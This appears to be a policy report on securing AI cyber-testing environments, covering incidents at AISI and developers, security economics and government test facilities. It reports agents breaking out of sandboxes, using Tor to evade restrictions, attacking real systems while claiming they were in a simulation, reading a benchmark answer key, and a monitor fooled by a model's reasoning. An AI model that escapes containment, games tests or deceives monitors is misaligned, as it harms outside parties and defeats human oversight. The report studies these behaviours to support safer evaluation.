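- The task was hard, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could not succeed within the rules. (Agents also misbehaved in some runs with correct instructions.)
- Internet access was open, and AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran. It had accepted this risk with weaker models and did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved.
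- Nobody had told the agents to avoid deceiving people or to limit their use of the internet. The prompt did list which networks they could attack and several systems that were off limits.

AISI discovered the activity on the morning of 28 July, when its general security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. Staff began reviewing the agent's work within minutes. They terminated every run and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert, but by then the activity had lasted up to three days. The agent had used Tor to get around restrictions on GitHub, the website that hosts the open-source project. If it had used only ordinary web traffic, AISI might have taken longer to notice.

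Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said in Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*, "Relying on detection alone after the fact of an incident will not be enough."

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and committed to three changes before resuming them. On 1 October the AI Security Institute reported that it had made all three, with support from the NCSC, and could resume most evaluation work:

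- Finer network controls, which AISI already used in its other evaluations, now limit what an agent can reach, and staff have to justify any internet access.
- Monitoring follows each run live and can flag or block actions outside the task.
- Test designers assume that a capable model may exceed its instructions, and check that the intended route to a solution works.

AISI described this as the first phase of the work. It had also begun auditing past evaluations for similar behaviour it might have missed.

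The pause came at a time when AISI's access to new models was uncertain. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported on 25 September that neither company was expected to submit its newest models to AISI. But AISI published results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra three days later, and for GPT-6.2 Astra in December.

### Why the agents kept going

In August AISI said it intended to work with METR on an independent review, whose scope they were still settling. AISI and Anthropic published analyses on 23 October. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) rebuilt AISI's test as a simulation and reran it. Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was targeting were part of the exercise, and gave invalid justifications for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when researchers asked directly,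 that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly, but to a lesser extent.

In July, Anthropic called its own testing incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, which had apparently believed they were in a simulation. But by September it had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards that belief despite considerable evidence against it. When its researchers reran part of the Mythos 5 transcript with clearer signs that the setting was real, the model still attacked, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

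The problem persists in later models. In Anthropic's replication of the incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time. AISI found in September that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. These rates are hard to apply to the real world, because a model that dismisses its surroundings as simulated is correct when it is in a simulation. But Mythos 5 had used the same excuse when the people involved were real, and Järviniemi and colleagues advise testers to count such behaviour as evidence of a fault in the model even in a simulation.

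For operators, AISI (2026) drew the practical conclusion that a test environment has to prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

### Does a cyber test need the live internet?

Technology firms have isolated their sandboxes for a generation so that malware samples and unfinished apps cannot damage anything outside. Insurance Journal's *AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks* (2026) reports that the testing incidents led some specialists to question this isolation, even though open connections had caused most of the damage.

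Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, argues that tests should be realistic. Real attackers use the internet to find tools, read documentation and research their targets, so a sealed test may make a model look weaker than it is, and a developer could then release it with too few safeguards. TNW's *AI firms debate connecting test sandboxes to the internet after breaches* (2026) points out that Irregular has a commercial interest in this debate. Irregular's own errors also caused several of the incidents. But AISI, which had no commercial interest, had opened its ranges for the same reason.

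The first reason to isolate test environments is to protect people outside them, who never agreed to take part in the test. These people may not learn that an agent has attacked them, as Anthropic's experience with the first two organisations suggests. Anthropic believes none of its four incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended.

Internet access is meant to make a test's measurements better, but it can also spoil them. OpenAI's agents used it to search for answers. When the American firm Frontier Security tested Kimi K3 using AISI's benchmark software, the model downloaded the benchmark's files from GitHub and read the answer key.

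Controlled access is a middle option. Agents get copies of common tools and documentation inside the range, and monitored connections to a few approved services. Lahav and others have suggested this for certain models, and AISI has adopted a version of it. It would address most of the concern about realism, because agents could still look for tools and choose among them. Some realism would still be lost, since an operator cannot predict everything an agent might look for.

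However, controlled access failed in two of these cases. OpenAI's agents could reach only the package server, and they broke through it. Frontier Security blocked most of the web during the Kimi K3 test, but its list of approved sites, drawn up for maintaining software packages, included GitHub. Operators therefore have to treat every approved service as a possible way out and remove any that the test does not need.

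Live monitoring needs similar care. Anthropic tested several monitors on the records of its first three incidents. Those that block actions as they happen reliably caught the behaviour. A type that reads the model's reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's argument that everything was simulated.

For most tests, the evidence supports starting with a sealed range and adding connections one at a time. The tester then has to justify each connection by explaining why it would change the result.

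### What a common facility would change

These cases weaken any claim that government operation is safer in itself. Private environments failed at OpenAI and Irregular, and so did one at AISI, a well-funded government institute with specialist staff. AISI discovered its incident within three days, compared with 54 days at OpenAI and about seven months for Anthropic's January case. It also published an account a week after the alert, whereas Google's case took about four months to become public. But one government incident is not enough for a general comparison, and the agent's use of Tor made that incident easier to spot.

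A common facility could prevent misunderstandings like the one between Anthropic and Irregular. One operator would control the facility's outside connection, test it before every run and give each developer the same written description of what an agent can reach. ComplexDiscovery notes that the contracts dividing responsibility between developers and their testers are not public. A private firm could make these improvements too, and Irregular plans a clearer process for agreeing on each test's setup with its customers.

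Monitoring is a stronger reason to share a facility. Irregular found that existing tools flag most of what an agent legitimately does in a hacking test, because the agent is supposed to attack. Operators need software that can distinguish attacks on the range from attacks on outside systems. Every developer that runs such tests has this problem, and a shared facility could pay to solve it once. It could also prepare and check its ranges well in advance. Irregular typically has 48 to 72 hours to run thousands of simulations before a model's release, which leaves little time to investigate an odd result.

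Other causes would remain in a government facility. Testers would still switch off safeguards to measure a model's full ability, agents would still persist with tasks they could not solve, and the facility's software would still contain undiscovered flaws. A public operator could also rely on an outdated judgement about risk, as AISI did. Developers would still have to secure their own research systems, because a testing facility would not have hosted the training runs in which OpenAI's agents first reached the internet.

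Sharing a test facility would make some of the dangers worse. One supplier's open connections affected four developers in 2026, and a single error at a facility that tested every frontier model could affect all of them. Agents from different companies could also help one another, as they did in AISI's test through material left on a public website. At OpenAI, agents working on separate tasks used their message board to divide the work and pool their computing power. To prevent this between competitors' models, a common facility would need separate machines for each developer and shared services that no agent can write to.

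A serious incident at a shared test environment would also interrupt testing for every developer that relied on it. AISI's highest-risk cyber evaluations stopped for about two months. If every developer had depended on AISI's ranges, each would have had to delay its tests or release a model without them. Developers would therefore need a second environment, with a different operator and design, to use while the first was closed.

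## Would AI developers buy enough security without public help?

The economic argument for public help is that a developer is likely to spend too little on containment, because it pays the whole cost while other people get much of the benefit. Hugging Face, for example, had no part in planning the test that sent OpenAI's agents into its systems, but it still had to deal with the intrusion. Competition adds to the problem, because a company that spends less on security can release its models earlier. To resist the most capable attackers, a developer also needs knowledge that only governments hold and that it cannot buy.

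### Losses that fall on others

A developer has a reason to guard its model's weights, because it would lose the advantage it paid for if they were stolen. But a thief could also distribute the model widely without its safeguards, as Gekker and colleagues point out. People harmed by its misuse would have no contract with the developer and might never learn where the model came from. An essay from the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, describes a foreign state planting a hidden backdoor in a model for use in a future war. The developer might lose nothing for years, since its peacetime profits would stay the same.

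Companies that only use AI face a similar gap. According to *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026), an AI agent with access to many systems can spread the damage from a breach to customers, partners and critical infrastructure, and a firm deciding whether to deploy the agent has little reason to count those losses.

*Applying Public Health Systematic Approaches to Cybersecurity* (2026) treats cybersecurity as a public good, like vaccination programmes and epidemic monitoring. The comparison fits published warnings better than a locked server room, because the developer who owns the room is the first to benefit from the lock.

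Security spending can also harm others. If spies would accept any developer's frontier model, a developer that hardens its systems may divert them to a rival. The public gains little until the weakest developer improves its security. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a RAND report (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), describes the same weak-link problem in the US electricity grid and the payment card industry, where one careless member could endanger everyone connected to it. Both industries eventually wrote security rules for all their members.

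### Rivals and the cost of going first

Developers may see security as a costly constraint that slows their work, according to Mitch and colleagues. Former employees of frontier laboratories have described lax security, which they attributed to a wish not to slow progress. If every developer had to take the same precautions, none would fall behind its competitors by taking them.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three laboratories that compete for a commercial prize while sharing the risk of a catastrophe. Each decides how much of its computing power to spend on making its AI more capable. In the model, laboratories that race take 18 months to go from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Under a common rule that served their joint interest, they would take 69 months. If only one laboratory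 slowed to that pace, the others would slow only part of the way, and much of the reduction in risk would be lost.

The model is about speed and does not cover security budgets, and its inputs come from a scenario rather than measurements. Gan also chose a strength of competition that would make racing laboratories put half of their computing power into research, so the result is not evidence that real laboratories race that hard. The reasoning still applies to security, because a developer that delays a release to strengthen its defences bears the whole delay but shares the added safety with everyone.

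Competition can also lead firms to invest more in safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) gives the example of travel agencies that use chatbots. An agency whose chatbot gives bad legal advice loses money and reputation, so each agency has a reason to make its chatbot safer than its competitors'. In Tsoy's model, such firms generally invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. But the company that supplies the underlying AI model may invest too little, because the firms it serves keep part of the benefit.

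Tsoy's model excludes catastrophic risks. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) argues that markets discipline companies much less for accidents that hurt strangers than for those that hurt their customers. The theft of model weights mostly hurts strangers, because a customer's chatbot works as well after the theft as before.

### Knowledge of attackers

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that developers lack governments' access to classified threat intelligence. *The Adversarial Discount* (Bono, 2026) helps explain why this matters. An attacker can choose among many ways into a system, so a defender has to watch all of them. But extra ways in give the attacker no extra advantage if signs of an attack in one place fully reveal what to look for everywhere else. Bono concludes, partly from reasoning outside the formal model, that pooling information can matter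 more than each firm's own spending.

Developers could pool what they see on their own networks without government help, but they would still lack what intelligence agencies learn by watching the attackers.

### The Gordon-Loeb model

In 2002 Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb, professors at the University of Maryland, published a simple model of how much a firm should spend on security. Each extra dollar makes a breach less likely, but helps less than the dollar before it. One version of the model gives the probability of a breach as

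S(z) = v / (αz + 1)

Here z is the firm's spending, v is the probability of a breach if it spends nothing, and α measures how much protection a dollar buys. If a breach would cost the firm an amount L, its total expected cost is

z + L × v / (αz + 1)

The firm should keep spending until one more dollar reduces its expected loss by exactly one dollar. Solving for that point gives

z = (√(αvL) − 1) / α

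Suppose a developer without protection has an even chance of losing its weights (v = 0.5), α is 10⁻⁷ per dollar, and a theft would cost it $200 million. Then αvL is 10 and its square root is about 3.16. The developer spends about $22 million on security, and the remaining risk is 0.5 divided by 3.16, or 16%.

Now suppose the theft would also cost other people $1.8 billion, bringing the total social loss to $2 billion. Then αvL is 100 and its square root is 10, so the best spending is $90 million and the remaining risk is 5%. The additional $68 million would prevent about $216 million in expected losses. The developer would get only about $22 million of that saving, so it would not spend the additional money if it cared only about profit.

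The same formula gives the best spending for other losses:

| Loss that the spender counts | Best spending | Remaining breach risk |
|---|---|---|
| $50 million | $6 million | 32% |
| $200 million | $22 million | 16% |
| $1 billion | $61 million | 7% |
| $2 billion | $90 million | 5% |

These numbers are illustrative, and nobody knows v for a frontier developer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed public case of weight theft up to December 2025, which could mean that the defences work or that victims have not noticed.

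The model also treats an attack as a fixed hazard, like a storm, but attackers change their methods in response to defences, as Cordes (2011) stresses. It leaves out the firm's rivals and the time researchers lose to security procedures. It assumes the firm can buy protection one dollar at a time, although some protection, such as a sealed building, requires a large single purchase.

The result is very sensitive to α, which is probably much lower against a capable state than against ordinary criminals. If α were ten times smaller, the developer with $200 million at stake would spend nothing, because even the first dollar would reduce its expected loss by no more than a dollar. The best spending for society would rise to $216 million and still leave a 16% risk. Private budgets may therefore fall furthest short against the most capable attackers on RAND's scale.

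### Mandates, liability, subsidies and direct supply

An externality justifies some intervention, but a government can correct one without building anything. It could order the developer in the example to spend $90 million, make the developer pay for the harm it causes, or share the cost of its defences.

A mandate binds every developer at once, which removes the disadvantage of going first. The US electricity industry began with voluntary standards, and some companies did not fully follow them. Congress made enforcement possible in 2005, two years after the grid's largest blackout. Voluntary promises about AI could have the same weakness. Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes it as a set of voluntary commitments, and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating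 ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up one of its terms as "police yourselves". The accord provides for safety controls and audits but, as Gan notes, sets no penalties.

But mandates need capable inspectors. Mitch and colleagues report that the number of staff investigating breaches of US health records fell by 30% between 2010 and 2023, reaching 60 at one point, while incidents and complaints rose substantially. Officials had not updated the cybersecurity guidance for chemical plants in more than a decade. In Tsoy's model, minimum standards raise safety investment, but strict ones cut profits and could drive the AI supplier out of the market.

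Under liability, the developer would choose its own precautions and pay for any harm that resulted. If courts could reliably make it pay the full $2 billion, it would choose to spend the $90 million without being told to. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) proposes giving individuals the right to sue companies that lose their data after failing to follow reasonable security practices. People harmed through the use of a stolen model would have a harder case, because they would have to trace the harm back through the criminals and the thief to the developer.

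A company also cannot pay more than it has. In the example, a start-up with only $50 million to lose would spend about $6 million and be left with a 32% risk, whatever damages a court might award. Trout found that the technology giants could almost certainly survive a liability of $20 billion, while many start-ups could not. Liability also does not deter the worst outcomes. An anonymous respondent in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, pointed out that no developer would be held liable for human extinction.

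Subsidies avoid litigation but cost a lot. The developer in the example bears a tenth of the total loss, so the government would have to pay 90 cents of every dollar to get it to spend $90 million. That comes to $81 million, part of which would replace money the developer was going to spend anyway. *Measuring the performance of investments in information security startups* (2024) cites work by Gordon and others showing that the success of government incentives depends on whether firms choose a good mix of protections and are willing to increase their budgets.

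Direct supply by government is the only tool that works when a developer needs something that neither money nor a legal order can produce. A regulator could require a company to check job applicants against foreign intelligence files, but only a government can search those files. The same applies to secret warnings, attack methods that a state keeps for its own use, and tests on networks whose design is classified. Ordinary ranges, sandboxes and security advice do not require direct supply, because a government could pay a private firm to provide them, although a public facility might be cheaper if its users shared the fixed costs. A data centre able to resist attacks by the most capable states is a borderline case. IFP thinks one is unlikely to be built without government support and would cost tens of billions of dollars, but much of that support could be funding.

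Mitch and colleagues compared four ways of improving developers' security. The option they rated lowest for security combined self-regulation with government help on standards, intelligence, penetration testing and staff vetting. They expected it to improve only some areas and reach only willing companies. They rated mandatory government standards highest for security, but also the most burdensome. These ratings are informed judgements, because the researchers had too little public data to establish which earlier schemes had produced the best security. Still, the ratings suggest that services work better when they add to rules than when they replace them.

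### The case for leaving security to developers

The largest developers seem able to afford security without public help. In mid-2025, according to Trout, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon each had net assets of hundreds of billions of dollars. Anthropic was then worth about $60 billion. When it went public in November 2026, it sold about $81 billion of shares, the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*. The $90 million in the example is about a thousandth of that sum.

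These companies also have more to lose than the example assumes. A developer that would lose half of the $2 billion in a theft would spend $61 million on its own and reduce the risk to 7%, close to the social optimum of 5%. A company whose value depends on a few models might lose even more.

Such a developer can often buy what it lacks. SpecterOps, which helped build The Last Ones, sells ranges to AI companies and governments, and its *Enterprise-Scale Cyber Ranges for AI Evaluations* advertises dozens of ready-made scenarios with hosting included. Irregular's *Introducing Frontier AI Security* lists work for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and SecurityWeek's *Irregular Raises $80 Million for AI Security Testing Lab* shows that investors expect the market to grow. A free public competitor could drive such firms out of business and leave developers with one supplier instead of several.

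Some of the tools are already free. In September 2026 the chipmaker NVIDIA released its Open Agent Safety Platform, and more than 100 organisations committed to using it (Johnson 2026, *As AI world debates security, NVIDIA releases open source tools for agents*). The platform includes OpenShell, open-source software that lets operators limit which files, networks, tools and credentials an agent can use, and test whether those limits hold. A separate processor can monitor the agent from outside the computer it is using. NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, calls sandboxing a solvable engineering problem and opposes government mandates on the industry unless they promote growth.

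Independent evaluators have also begun working inside AI laboratories. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR employees access similar to that of its own staff. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November, describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

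This is good evidence that large developers can obtain sandboxes, ranges and outside scrutiny without the state, but weaker evidence that they obtain enough. The gap in the Gordon-Loeb example arises because a developer bears only part of the loss, and a rich developer may bear as small a share as a poor one. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some companies have promised to protect their model weights against crime syndicates and insiders, while others have made no public security commitment. When IFP's essay appeared, Google DeepMind planned only SL2 protection for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties.

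The private alternatives don't cover everything either. Irregular's customers could afford a specialist supplier, and four of them still had test environments open to the internet. OpenShell could make such a mistake easier to find, if someone sets it up correctly and checks it. Embedded evaluators can report a weakness, but they depend on the developer to fix it.

For the largest developers, the case for public supply is therefore limited to services that nobody else can sell them. If they spend too little on other security, a mandate or liability would address the cause more directly than a free testing range.

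### Small developers and academic groups

Small developers may also lack the money for adequate security. In mid-2025, Trout put the annualised revenue of the French company Mistral at about $30 million and that of the Canadian company Cohere at about $100 million. The $22 million that even a selfish developer spends in the example would have taken most of Mistral's revenue. Strict mandates would burden companies of this size most, and Mitch and colleagues warn that such mandates could keep new firms out of the market.

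However, many small developers have less to protect. A company that plans to publish its weights loses little if someone steals them first, and stealing a model well behind the frontier gives criminals little beyond what they can already download. These companies still need a safe place to run agents, and so do academic groups. The main obstacle is expertise. A university could pay for the computing, but few university groups employ someone who can build and monitor a test network.

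*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* recommends subsidised security services for ordinary institutions that lack money and skill, including small healthcare and education providers. The same reasoning applies to small AI developers. A voucher for a commercial testing range might serve them just as well as access to a state-run range, as long as suppliers accept small customers.

By number of users, the largest gap is probably among small developers and academic groups, but most of the potential harm comes from the strongest models, which large companies usually own. The two categories can overlap. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, for instance, was capable enough to complete The Last Ones. A company with a capable model and a modest security budget has the strongest claim to help, because its model poses a serious risk to others and it can't pay for the security it needs.

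### Moral hazard

Protection against a loss can weaken the incentive to avoid it, an effect economists call moral hazard. *The Evolution of Cyberinsurance* gives the example of firms that neglect their security once they have insurance. Free government services could have the same effect. If a government gave the developer in the Gordon-Loeb example $20 million worth of the protection it was going to buy anyway, the developer would cut its own spending from about $22 million to under $2 million. The breach risk would stay at 16%, and taxpayers would pay for most of the developer's security.

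The outcome is better if a service makes the developer's own spending more effective. When α is ten times smaller, the developer spends nothing. If an intelligence agency's warnings then doubled α, the developer would spend about $21 million, and the risk would fall from 50% to 35%. A developer already spending $22 million, with the original α, would cut its budget to about $17 million after the same doubling, but its risk would still fall from 16% to 11%. This favours services that developers cannot buy and that complement their own defences.

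A developer might also respond by taking more risk, such as running more dangerous tests because it expects the state to contain them. Governments cannot credibly promise to let a vital industry fail, and Trout calls the carelessness this encourages "charity hazard". Another reason for caution is that, in Gan's model, making every laboratory put a quarter of its computing power into safety lowers the probability of catastrophe only from 75% to 54%, because the laboratories are safer at any given speed but still racing. A common rule on research lowers it to 4%.

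Insurers deal with moral hazard by inspecting their customers, tying premiums to the care they take and leaving them with part of each loss. A government could likewise require developers to reach a baseline level of security at their own expense before they received free help, and charge full price for anything a private firm also sells. There is a precedent in American nuclear law, which required plant operators to buy private insurance to get government backing for larger losses. Concern about charity hazard later led the government to phase out its part in favour of a pool funded by the industry. The US terrorism insurance programme does not try to match its charges to risk, and Trout cites evidence that it has created moral hazard among insurers.

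Such conditions have to vary with the size of the developer. Requiring every user to reach SL3 first would be reasonable for Google, but it would exclude most of the small developers and university groups that have no alternative.

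## Which government test facilities can AI developers use now?

As of December 2026, developers can ask the American or British government to test their models, and anyone can download the British government's testing software for free. State-run facilities where developers can run their own dangerous tests are much harder to find. Most public facilities either give a government information about other people's models or help government agencies use AI. The main exceptions are the US Energy Department's laboratories, which accept some companies and academics as partners, and a set of European sites for testing ordinary AI products.

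### CAISI's agreements with developers

CAISI, the US Commerce Department's testing body, tests models under voluntary agreements with their developers. It announced the first two agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024, and has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. Google, Microsoft and xAI signed in May 2026. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased leading models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

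The agreements cover joint research and tests before and after a model's release. Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with weaker safeguards or none. Experts from other agencies can take part, and they give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, an interagency group on AI and national security.

The agreements also support testing in classified environments, which CAISI needs when a test contains classified information. For example, to check whether a model could help someone design a nuclear weapon, testers may have to compare its answers with information they cannot put on an ordinary server. NIST does not specify whether a developer must hand over a copy of its weights for such a test.

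Developers probably learn at least some of the results, since NIST lists voluntary product improvements among the purposes of the agreements. The public learns much less. CAISI has stopped publishing its research, and Congress began asking why in August, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story on ABC News.

CAISI is also unsettled. One director lost the job within days of being hired in April, the next resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST is now filling in. Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear political pressure could change or mute CAISI's findings, while others think closer contact with the president could bring it more money.

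The federal government now uses "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" (Terrill, 2026, *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon*). CAISI has become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

### Executive Order 14409

President Trump created another route to government testing on 2 June 2026, when he signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). The testing covers only a model's ability to hack. The order gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to design the process with other officials.

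A developer would first ask the government whether a model still in development counts as a "covered frontier model". Officials would measure the model's hacking ability with classified benchmarks, and the director of the NSA, the US signals intelligence agency, would decide after consulting other officials. If the model qualified, the developer could give the government access to it for up to 30 days. The developer and the government would also choose trusted partners together, who would get early access to the model and use it to strengthen critical infrastructure.

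The 30 days end when the developer releases the model to those partners, so the public release could come much later. This could give testers at least ten times as long as Irregular typically has before a release. However, 30 days is the maximum, so a developer in a hurry could offer less.

The order provides for confidentiality, cybersecurity, protection against insiders and protection of intellectual property, but does not specify where the model would run. Agencies share their assessments with developers "as appropriate". Because the benchmarks are classified, a developer might learn that its model had crossed the threshold without learning which tasks it had solved, and would then have little information to guide improvements to its safeguards.

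The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order does not define a covered frontier model and relies on money that Congress had already approved for other work. It adds that some risky models could escape review if a major developer declined to take part, if officials set narrow criteria, or if the review was too short. Participants could also face more probing questions about their models' design, training data and red-teaming results.

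A White House official said that the framework was complete by its 1 August deadline and that talks on the next steps had begun (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). But the White House did not release the document, the test metrics or a start date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*), and would not disclose who had seen the framework (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*).

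The framework was still secret in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). By then it had prompted a lawsuit, described in Hale's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (2026). Because of the secrecy, a small developer cannot find out whether it could apply, what it would have to hand over or what it would get back.

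A companion memorandum of 5 June may eventually be more useful to developers. It directs the defence and energy secretaries, the director of national intelligence and the NSA to work with industry on securing data centres and advanced AI. The memorandum does not itself create a facility, but the Congressional Research Service says this work could include joint testing and technical support.

### Why the American scheme is voluntary

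The order explicitly rules out using its testing provisions to create a mandatory licence or approval for new models. The president probably had little choice. A month earlier, in *Kicking the Tires*, Ball and Frazier (2026) had looked for a law that would let a president force developers to submit models for vetting and found none that fitted well.

The strongest candidate was the Defense Production Act of 1950, which Congress passed so that the government could obtain essential goods in an emergency. Ball and Frazier considered three of its parts:

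- Title I lets the president make companies accept and prioritise contracts needed for national defence, but vetting a model is not a contract for goods.
- Title III provides loans and grants to increase production of critical materials, so it can encourage companies but not force them to take a test.
- Title VII lets the government collect information from companies, including by inspecting their records and property, in order to find weak points in defence supply chains.

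President Biden used the Defense Production Act in 2023 to order developers to test their models, and President Trump rescinded that order in 2025. Ball and Frazier argue that the act's Title VII power to collect information was never meant to support a system for governing AI models. They briefly dismiss two other laws, one on economic emergencies and one on communications, because courts would probably reject the interpretations needed to apply them to American developers. Their article is a preliminary legal argument, and a court could disagree.

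They think developers would volunteer anyway, because a company that skipped federal testing would face a public backlash, and perhaps a stricter law, if criminals then used its model for a wave of attacks. In their proposal, CAISI would test a model two or three weeks before release. If it found a serious threat, CISA's director could decide that a significant incident was likely to occur imminently, and then draw on an existing fund to help possible victims check and protect their networks. The developer would receive none of this money.

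Government pressure can make a voluntary scheme less voluntary. The Congressional Research Service mentions that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities. A developer that knows this may not feel free to refuse a request for early access. Congress could also replace the voluntary approach, and a bill before it would mandate evaluations of certain models before release.

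All of these legal difficulties concern forcing developers to take part. A government that opened a voluntary cyber range would need money, staff and a host agency, but probably no new power over AI companies.

### Other American facilities

In July 2026 NIST, which houses CAISI, also unveiled a platform called the AI Technology Evaluation. It will supply exclusive data for grading models' performance in selected areas, according to *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026). Such data can make a test fairer, because a model cannot have memorised answers that its developer never had. But a grading service does not give developers a safe place to let an agent attack a network.

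The US Department of Energy (DOE) has dedicated AI testbeds at seven of its national laboratories. They range from single processors to systems of several hundred linked computers, and exist mainly to try out new chips and computer designs. DOE staff also use them to red-team AI models for risks including cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction. The laboratories can store every category of information from open science to classified data, so they already have much of what a sealed test of a dangerous model would require.

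Some testbeds are open to outside researchers through the laboratory that hosts them. Others are available through joint projects with federal agencies, universities and American companies. A developer could propose a project and run its model on the laboratory's machines. However, a joint project is a slow way to test a model before release, because both sides have to agree on the project's purpose and terms. DOE also publishes much of its research when it can, which would suit an academic group better than a company with an unreleased model.

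DOE's description of the testbeds is also somewhat old. It calls CAISI the AI Safety Institute, a name the government dropped in June 2025, so the terms of access may have changed.

The Federal AI Sandbox is run by MITRE, a nonprofit organisation that operates several federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs). FFRDCs do research for the government and face restrictions on outside work. The sandbox uses a supercomputer in Ashburn, Virginia, with 248 NVIDIA H100 chips (MITRE, 2026). Federal agencies have used it since 2024 to train and test models for tasks such as weather forecasting, processing benefits and defending infrastructure.

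All of MITRE's federal sponsors can use the sandbox, but private developers do not qualify. The hardware would be adequate for many tests. Its chips have almost 20 terabytes of memory in total, and a model with a trillion weights takes up about one terabyte at one byte per weight. Security might be a bigger obstacle. The sandbox is approved for controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive but not secret, and a developer that protects its weights against foreign intelligence services would probably want stronger protection.

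The Pentagon's sandboxes, too, are for its own staff. U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1534 ("Digital sandbox environments for artificial intelligence")* (2025), part of the defence act for 2026, required the department to set up a task force on AI sandboxes by 1 April 2026. Its definition of a sandbox includes isolation from operational systems, as in a dangerous test, but the purpose is to help military and civilian staff, including people with little technical skill, learn to use AI and build their own tools.

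The task force has to list the department's existing sandboxes, match them to users' needs and save money through shared licences. It also has to speed up the "authority to operate", a senior official's formal decision to accept the risks of running a system. The task force will close on 1 January 2030. Section 1533 creates a team to set standards for models that the department develops or buys, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). Those standards might apply to a developer that supplies the department, but they would not let it book a test.

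### The UK AI Security Institute

Britain set up AISI in November 2023, under the name AI Safety Institute. Its founding paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, argued that developers' own safety research had no common standard of quality, and that only governments could run evaluations related to national security because these require very sensitive knowledge. In Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute and Alan Turing Institute* (2025), a minister described AISI's purpose as equipping governments with a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI. AISI therefore works mainly for governments, although developers also benefit.

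AISI has more than 100 technical staff, has tested over 30 of the most advanced models and has access agreements with the major frontier developers, according to DSIT, the science and technology department that oversaw it. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, AISI was the only government organisation outside the United States given access for safety testing, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

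This access depends on the developers' consent. AISI has no regulatory power, and its researchers do not receive information about how companies train their leading models. Access can also depend on a developer's servers, which limited the tests AISI and CAISI could run on Kimi K3. In Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*, the Labour MP Anneliese Dodds complained that AISI's analysis had not prevented the chatbot Grok from producing more than three million sexualised images, and asked whether Britain should review its voluntary approach. The minister replied that the law already covered many of those images and that the government was still discussing further policy.

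AISI's red team comes closer to a service for developers. The New York Times reported that the team recently took about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot. AISI tells companies about the problems it finds, and the companies try to fix them and report back. In Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the AI minister said that AISI's tests had identified many vulnerabilities in developers' models. Companies get this expert criticism for free, but AISI decides what to attack and shares much of its research only with certain agencies and companies.

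Any developer can use Inspect, AISI's open-source software for evaluating AI models, without asking permission. A tester supplies a set of tasks, a method for the model to attempt them and a rule for scoring the results. Inspect runs the attempts and records them. It can also run an agent's commands inside a container or a virtual machine. DSIT calls Inspect an international reference point for AI evaluations.

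Inspect saves a small developer months of programming and makes its results easier to compare with other people's. The developer still has to supply the computers, set up the network and watch the test. A mistake in that work can spoil the result, as it did in Frontier Security's test of Kimi K3.

In 2025 ministers intended to make AISI an arm's-length body, a public organisation with some independence from ministers, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Government to invest over £2 billion in the UK's AI ecosystem*. But in July 2026 Computer Weekly reported that AISI would become part of the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet.

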